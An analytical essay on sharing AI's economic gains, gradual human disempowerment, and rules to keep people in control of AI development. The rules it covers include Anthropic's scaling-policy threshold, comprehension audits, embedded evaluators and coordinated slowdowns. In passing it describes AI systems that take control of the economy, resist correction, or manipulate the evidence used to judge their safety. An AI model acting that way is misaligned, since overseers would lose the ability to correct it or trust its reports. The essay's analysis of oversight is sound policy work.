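The table assumes that OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion and that a payout of 5%, as in the Sanders bill, is split equally among 340 million Americans.

| Public stake | Value of fund | Payment per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of OpenAI | $14 billion | $2 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $70 billion | $10 |
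| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Fund large enough to pay $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $12,000 |

Even the Sanders fund would pay far less than most people earn by working. It would have to become nearly 12 times as large to pay everyone $1,000 a month. That could happen if AI transforms the economy, which is when people would most need the money. Korinek and Lockwood value public shareholdings partly as insurance, because the shares would pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it replaces most work.

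The 5% payout may also be too high. If the shares returned 3% a year after inflation, the fund would shrink by about 2% a year and halve in roughly 35 years. Norway limits its politicians to spending 3% of its oil fund a year, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). At that rate, the Sanders fund would pay about $620 per person.

Another option, universal basic capital, would give each person a right to part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these rights. If they could, those who needed cash would sell, and ownership would become concentrated again.

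Most of these schemes would share the gains only within one country. If the Sanders fund paid everyone in the world equally, each person would get about $43 a year. Countries without leading AI companies would have to buy shares, tax AI services where people use them, or rely on other countries' generosity. The British MP Liam Byrne (2026) has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*.

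### Cheap AI services

People everywhere could also gain through low prices, without any government paying them. If AI companies compete, good medical or legal advice might cost almost nothing.

But low prices help less if other things become more expensive. Suppose a household spends $30 of every $100 on services that AI makes 90% cheaper, and $40 on housing and energy. If demand from data centres and robot factories doubles the price of housing and energy, the household needs $113 to buy what $100 bought before. Someone with no income can't afford housing, however cheap services such as advice become.

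Today's low prices may not last either. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI companies are charging little for now to grow quickly.

### What happens when nobody needs people's work

The main objection to the optimists accepts that all these mechanisms could work, and doubts that governments would keep using them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In outline, it goes like this:

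1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI may replace people in most of these roles.
3. Companies and governments would then depend less on people.
4. Institutions that depend less on people tend to serve them less.
5. Voting, ownership and law would not make up for the loss.

If all five are true, most people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to take power.

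The first premise has good historical support. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they may refuse an order to shoot. The second premise is a forecast. It could fail in the first of Growiec and colleagues' two cases, where some essential tasks still need people and those who can do them keep their bargaining power.

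For the fourth premise, Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position. This is a problem for the optimists, because the taxes that would pay for a basic income could also make the government less dependent on the people receiving it.

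The fifth premise is the most open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues support it by arguing that losses in one area lead to losses in another. Companies that replace workers with AI get richer and can spend more on lobbying against the taxes that would be used to share the money. AI could also write much of what people read, and so influence how they vote. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones.

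Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. People could receive a generous basic income for a long time under the first outcome, so the payments alone wouldn't be evidence that they were still in control.

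### Whether everyone would lose power, or only most people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that although human wages may disappear, the income would not therefore go to AI, because humans own the machines by default. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied workers might keep them low, or governments could tax them heavily and give the money to people. The reply also questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power, especially if they had honest AI advisers to warn them.

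A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can answer that people can own something on paper without controlling it. British tax officials collect money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. Property also depends on a state willing to enforce it, and someone who can't earn a living has no other income if the state takes their shares. Still, English kings didn't lose their power quietly. One was beheaded and another driven out, so the history gives little reason to think today's leaders would fail to notice or resist losing theirs.

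The reply is more convincing about owners and presidents than about everyone else. It offers little reassurance to people who own no shares and run no government because, even by its own account, AI could leave a small number of people extremely powerful. Its guess is that either this or a catastrophe from misaligned AI is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned systems.

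People also have more time to react to a slow loss of influence than to a sudden one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of a gradual loss describe people's influence declining while AI progress continues uninterrupted. Voters who saw their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress, though they would have to act while their votes still counted.

### When a small group takes power deliberately

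Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone wanting it, but a small group could also use AI to seize power on purpose. Amodei's example is a fully automated army of drones, which might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers would refuse. A government could also buy data from companies and use AI to work out intimate details of every citizen's life from it. In both cases AI removes the need for large numbers of people to cooperate, and that need now helps protect everyone else.

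Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving courts or a legal panel the power to switch off those that armies use abroad. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He worries about companies too, citing the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state. He says neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and he cites the independent trust at Anthropic, which he runs, as one check on a company's power.

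Public ownership could increase this danger, because a government that owns half of every leading AI company would be very powerful. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could use its voting shares to block companies' decisions. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) separates the plan's two aims, democratic control and a share of the profits, and supports both but prefers another way of reaching them. The aims don't have to go together, since shares without votes would still bring in money while giving the public no say in what the companies do.

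### What oil money shows

Many people already receive income without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote, own property and have legal rights, and politicians in democracies are often afraid to cut their pensions. A sceptic could reply that pensioners live among workers who pay for those pensions and expect to retire themselves. So the example shows that votes can protect people who don't work, but not that they would do so in a country where almost nobody works.

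Countries with oil come closer to the future case, because a lot of their income arrives without much labour. Reason, which opposes the Sanders plan, describes how differently they have used it:

- Alaska's fund has made payments to residents under laws that followed a constitutional amendment in 1976, although the amount varies as the state takes money for its budget.
- Norway limits how much its politicians can spend, but the public still argues about which companies are ethical enough to invest in.
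- Russia is draining its National Wealth Fund to pay for the war in Ukraine.
- Iran has used its development fund to finance armed groups.

Resource money therefore doesn't determine how a government behaves. Norway and Alaska had working elections before the oil money arrived, which suggests that it is better to set up the rules for sharing while people still have bargaining power. But oil states have always needed people to work as soldiers, officials and doctors, so even Norway's example doesn't show that sharing would survive full automation.

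The Hoover Institution points out that Norway built its fund from petroleum revenue, whereas the Sanders bill would start an AI fund by taking shares that investors already own. Those investors would have a strong reason to fight the bill in Congress and in court.

### Who has gained so far

Shareholders have gained a lot. According to Prospect, seven large American technology companies with major investments in AI now make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Share ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Growiec and colleagues put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Reason argues that AI is benefiting most Americans, not just the very rich, citing data on retirement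 savings.

Users have gained too, partly at investors' expense. Prospect reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in tens of billions of dollars while spending hundreds of billions, although Anthropic announced a profitable second quarter of 2026. But some people who may never use AI are paying more for electricity. Faivre and Cen note that a utility in Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres.

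The evidence on workers is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, but Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that AI lowered labour's share in European regions. None of this helps much in judging the case that worries pessimists, because share prices reflect what investors expect as well as what AI has already done, and nearly everyone who works for a living still has work to offer.

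Sharing the gains has some political support. Tilo's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, published by Human Resources Director in July 2026, reported that most Americans thought AI companies should hand over half their stock. But The New Republic, which supports the Sanders bill, expects it to struggle to pass. For now, there is more evidence that governments could share the gains than that they will.

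### Why sharing depends on who sets the goals

Every mechanism described here needs an institution that people still direct. Korinek and Lockwood's harvest tax, for example, assumes that AI systems will pay what they owe even if they own all the capital and pursue their own purposes. A tax office would have to find that capital, value it and collect the tax, probably with AI's help. Growiec and colleagues say that their policies would become irrelevant if AI took control of the economy, and they assume in the rest of their analysis that this doesn't happen.

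People can also lose control of AI without a takeover. In their model, a country's income is the same whether foreigners own the AI or the AI keeps the proceeds, because the money leaves the population either way. People would notice the difference only when they tried to change the arrangement. They can negotiate with a foreign government or vote out their own, but they can't do either with an AI that nobody can correct.

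The optimists' two arguments therefore partly depend on each other. A commission could hold half the shares in every AI company and still have only nominal oversight if it left every judgement to its AI advisers. The payments might continue for years, but the public would no longer decide how large they were or whether they continued.

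## Rules meant to keep people in control of AI development

Developers have a reason to drop human review when it slows them down, especially if a rival may drop it first and no outsider can stop either company. A rule can weaken that reason by making speed less valuable, binding rivals too, or giving an outsider the power to require review. Outsiders also need a way to check compliance, because the same competition gives companies a reason to break the rule secretly.

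### The threshold that Anthropic wrote for itself

AI companies wrote many of the existing rules themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for AI that automates research and development. Anthropic can cross it in either of two ways:

- Replacement. Its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
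- Acceleration. Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress will speed up even more if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress, at the old pace, in one year. Suppose a company normally triples its computing power each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the company would get two ninefold increases in a year, for a total increase of 81 times (9 × 9) rather than 18. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

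The arithmetic is exact, but the definition depends on what Anthropic expects and finds plausible. The company revised this threshold in April and again in July, and wrote that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, steady or slowing progress doesn't count as acceleration, even if it would be far slower without AI. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process. But the threshold measures ability and speed, and people can lose control without much change in either. Under this definition, AI could do most of the research, with people understanding little of it, before Anthropic crossed either line.

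Other researchers doubt that anyone can write a good threshold for this risk. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One of them said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger of an intelligence explosion.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

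Anthropic answered this question while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's prospectus, which tells investors about its business and risks, with the system card, or technical documentation, for its newest model.

| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
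| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration before |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expects |

The last two positions are consistent because the system card is about one model and the second amendment is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing all its scientists and engineers, so the model must have crossed the threshold through acceleration.

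It makes sense to let expectations count because a benchmark score only shows how fast research was going when a company built the model. By the time several scores reveal a faster trend, the company has already done the work. Anthropic, for example, has admitted that it missed an earlier acceleration. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

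But outsiders can't check an expectation unless they see the forecast behind it. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also removed its forecasts for future models, along with other material, from METR's public report.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that hide serious risks from investors can face lawsuits, so securities law may have made the decision public sooner than the safety policy would have. But no regulator vouches for the claim, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, carries the usual notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

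### What crossing it requires

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to do five things at this threshold: 

- run ambitious projects to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
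- get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its progress on all this in risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

The logs would let people investigate work that nobody reviewed at the time, though AI would do much of the searching. Anthropic could still rely on work before anyone there understood it.

Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole. Developers at this threshold should make a strong case that not even their own chief executive could misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Because AI may by then produce much of the evidence, developers should consider whether it has manipulated that evidence. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations by itself. It promises to delay its work only in certain situations:

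| Situation | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near the threshold can make a strong case for safety | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
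| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If a careless rival is close behind, neither commitment applies. Anthropic lacks the safe lead that the first requires, and its competitors aren't all careful, as the second requires. This is also when a company is most tempted to cut its review. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to the company.

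The company defends this as it defended dropping its pledge to pause, by arguing that stopping alone would let careless rivals set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz replies, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. That trust matters a great deal if the remedy for racing is an agreement. He also credits the earlier versions with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own policies.

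Even the outside review may not start automatically. Anthropic must get one when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its expected progress crosses the threshold, but that Mythos 5.2 doesn't. On a literal reading, the company could therefore have met its threshold without yet having a model that requires a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can request a review anyway, and Anthropic had already given METR access voluntarily.

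The trust also elects most of Anthropic's board, which must approve changes to the policy. This gives some power over the rules to people who have no shares to protect. Mowshowitz doubts that this is enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good governance body than a safety body.

### What Anthropic has told investors about full automation

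In the 2 November filing, Anthropic stated that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models entirely by itself, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company was considering a policy change to keep people in control of development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Such a change could fill a gap in the threshold by requiring Anthropic to show who directs the work as well as how fast it progresses.

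But investors also read that Anthropic needs more automation. Mowshowitz takes "closing the loop" to be the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't close the loop. In June, Anthropic had used the phrase for a future stage in which AI agents could build and train models themselves. So the company believes it must eventually do something it doesn't yet know how to do safely. It may find a safe way first, but it has a strong commercial reason to go ahead without one.

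Since crossing the threshold, Anthropic has mostly promised further analysis. McCandlish, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, said his promised report would cover the company's standing under it and new safety and security measures, ETV Bharat reported. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". A week later it amended its prospectus again and was still going ahead with the share sale.

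### Requiring people to approve, and to understand

A simpler rule would require a person to approve each improvement. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, called for a ban on AI copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The agreement between scientists from rival countries was an achievement, since the rule works best if everyone follows it. But an engineer could satisfy the rule by approving summaries she can't follow. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that an organisation can meaningfully comply only if the people who approve AI's work also understand it.

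Their comprehension audits, in which independent auditors ask researchers to explain their work, would test for this. The auditors examine a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents did it. Someone on the team must understand each important part, but no one person has to understand everything.

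How much they must understand depends on the subject:

| Subject | Understanding required |
| --- | --- |
| The design, how the code behaves, and the decisions behind it | Thorough |
| The main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field generally has |

The last row is a sensible concession, because a team can't explain what no scientist yet understands. It also limits the audits, because a team could pass by explaining every step of the training without knowing whether the resulting model has unintended aims.

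The auditors first study the code, the experiments and the records of past decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Researchers may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. The auditors ask how the contribution works, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what changed along the way, and they follow up on the answers. They then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, which the team can appeal.

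After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. If a group keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the releases its failures affected.

A modest number of audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

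1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If f is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. Auditors can do better than chance by looking for signs of trouble, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

### How a company could game the audits

The most obvious way for researchers to cheat is to cram before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by giving little notice and grading what people understood when they approved the work. Researchers have to disclose anything they learned afterwards, and auditors check their answers against the records. If a team avoids the meeting, the contribution goes on hold, just as it would if it had failed.

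AI could weaken some of these defences. A good AI assistant can write convincing design notes during the work, and auditors might take them as evidence that somebody was thinking about it. A company could also keep one well-informed person on each team to explain the work to auditors, while everyone else approved changes blindly. Auditors can refuse to hear from people who took no part in the work, but that wouldn't exclude this person. The company would at least still have somebody who understood each project.

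The penalty for failing an audit must also be large enough to deter teams. Suppose a team saves 20 days by not trying to understand its work, has a 5% chance of being audited, and is certain to fail if audited. Skipping the effort then loses the team time on average only if failing delays it by more than 400 days. A pause on one contribution would rarely cause that long a delay, so the audits depend heavily on the harsher penalties for repeated failure.

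If those penalties work, they reduce what a company gains by cutting review. They also put a check outside the company, provided that the auditors are independent and can stop a release. Bodkin and colleagues would let a company use its staff as auditors if it has no external ones, but then outsiders would have to trust the company again. Under their proposal, the company's managers also enforce the pause while auditors monitor them.

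Regulators already test people as well as products in some fields, such as when they certify the knowledge of nuclear plant operators. But engineers understand well how reactors work, and AI researchers can't yet say the same about their models. Finance has some of the most developed rules for checking automated decisions, but American bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance because it was new and changing quickly.

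### Evaluators inside the companies

Auditors can't choose a contribution to examine unless they know what a company is working on. One answer is to embed evaluators from an independent organisation in the company for long periods, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). METR's 11-week study of Anthropic was a separate project.

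Outside reviewers can find weak evidence, as METR did when it criticized the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), only 16 employees took part, but Anthropic relied on the survey because its model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Someone working at the company every day could raise such a problem before it got into a report.

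Evaluators' access can vary widely. Bodkin and colleagues describe one voluntary standard that covers evaluators' independence and their access to models and documents, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. A more demanding scheme, by Brundage and colleagues (2026), has four levels of assurance. From the second level up, auditors spend months with a company and can interview its staff. Auditors would need that kind of access to tell whether human review is still meaningful.

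Evaluators also need time. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to publish their comments within 30 days. METR spent much longer on its study, so it would help to have people in place who already know the company.

An embedded evaluator makes it harder for a company to cut review secretly. An evaluation organisation with staff at two rival companies could tell each whether the other was still reviewing its work, without sharing any research. Each company would have less reason to fear being the only careful one. But an evaluator who can only observe can't force a company to keep reviewing. METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic, yet Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Evaluators would be a stronger check if they could publish certain findings without permission, or if the company had agreed beforehand to stop when they raised particular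 concerns.

### Slowing down together

A coordinated slowdown directly addresses the fear of rivals. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that when Anthropic raised the idea in June, it said its global peers would have to agree and someone would have to be able to enforce the agreement. Amodei's September essay was more urgent. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes him as writing that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". His reasons included loss of control, misuse and serious economic disruption.

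Amodei set out three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, then the industry would coordinate its pace, and then countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company won't slow down alone, because it thinks slowing down would do no good unless the whole industry did the same.

Existing financial commitments make it harder to slow AI development. Observer reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, or about $194 million a day. A research pause wouldn't waste all of this money, since the computers could still serve customers, but the company needs fast revenue growth and is counting on better models to provide it.

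A slowdown also needs something that outsiders can measure. Bodkin and colleagues describe Amodei's proposal as using capability checkpoints. These would depend on tests, which are already running out of hard tasks. Lifland and colleagues (2026) instead propose capping the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and requiring them to wait before using a new model for AI research.

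A compulsory wait would reduce the incentive to cut review. The developer in the earlier example finishes a cycle in 28 days with review and 8 without it. If no company could use a new model for research until 20 days after training ended, the cycle would take 28 days either way, and dropping review would save no time. Companies could use the wait to evaluate the new model properly while they continued to use the previous one.

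The wait wouldn't guarantee a good review, because a company could just let the 20 days pass. It would also work only if someone could verify when training ended and which models the staff were using. Those facts are hard to see from outside, but an embedded evaluator could check them fairly easily. Total computing power may be easier to estimate from outside, because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, but it is harder to tell how much of it goes to research rather than to work for customers.

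### The White House accord and the opposition to slowing

The broadest American agreement so far doesn't slow anyone down. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The outside auditor could become a real check, and because all six companies signed, each has a little less reason to fear acting alone. But the accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court can enforce it.

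Trump has opposed stronger measures. The Associated Press reported on the day of the signing that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and earlier in September he had argued that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. ETV Bharat reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. His opposition is a serious obstacle to any plan that needs enforcement, because the American government is best placed to bind all the leading American companies at once.

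Some of the resistance comes from the companies that ask for rules. After the accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, included the remark in a list of the company's retreats, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If every company believes this, each will try to be first, even if it sincerely cares about safety. Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of costly choices, including delaying Claude Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53.

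SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, make company safety policies a legal requirement. These laws give regulators some power over the companies, but that power may not extend to internal research. Calvin complains that the separate document Anthropic wrote to comply with such laws has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally, which help build their successors. In Europe, the AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it leaves unclear how deep this understanding must be.

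A federal law could cover every American developer, but it could also replace stricter state laws. In October, Mowshowitz wrote about a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin thought the draft would make it extremely hard for the federal government to stop a company from developing or releasing a dangerous model, though he also found good provisions in it. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

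### The case against banning AI from AI research

If human review can't keep up with AI, the most direct remedy is to ban the use of AI to build AI. Research would then go no faster than people could work, and reviewers wouldn't have large amounts of AI output to check. Ball argues against such a ban in Hyperdimensional, although he supports laws that keep people in practical control.

Ball points out that researchers have used AI to improve AI for years, as engineers use software to write better software. A ban would therefore outlaw an ordinary practice to prevent a much narrower one, AI developing its successors with little or no human oversight. He compares this to the climate movement, which in his view went from opposing carbon emissions to treating energy use itself as suspect, even though it is closely correlated with wealth and health. He fears that worry about self-improvement will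 similarly lead governments to ban progress in areas such as biomedicine and to overlook economic growth, national security and competition with other countries.

He also argues that the dangerous abilities are often the useful ones. An AI that can design harmful chemicals may also find better materials, and one that finds software flaws may find ones that attackers already know about. A ban would also take away the AI tools that companies use for safety.

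Ball works for OpenAI, which would lose a lot from a ban, but he writes in a personal capacity, and his argument against a total ban is strong regardless of who employs him. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a researcher could get help from an AI model on her own laptop and leave little trace in the finished code. If only the honest companies complied, the others would gain an advantage.

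The argument is weaker against limits that leave most uses of AI alone. A company that had to wait 20 days before using a new model in research could still use older models for monitoring and security, and could still study biology. People may have to wait longer for a drug that faster research would have found. But Ball himself thinks even weak recursion could make the most capable systems considerably more dangerous within about a year, which is a reason to accept some delay.

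To enforce his preferred law, which would stop companies from handing control of development to AI, inspectors would need a way to tell when a company has done so. They could ask the people in charge why they chose to build a particular successor and what evidence would have made them reject it. Inspectors could learn more from the answers than from the amount of AI-written code or a signature on every decision, neither of which would be enough. People may still be directing the work when AI writes much of the code, and a person may sign a decision without understanding it.
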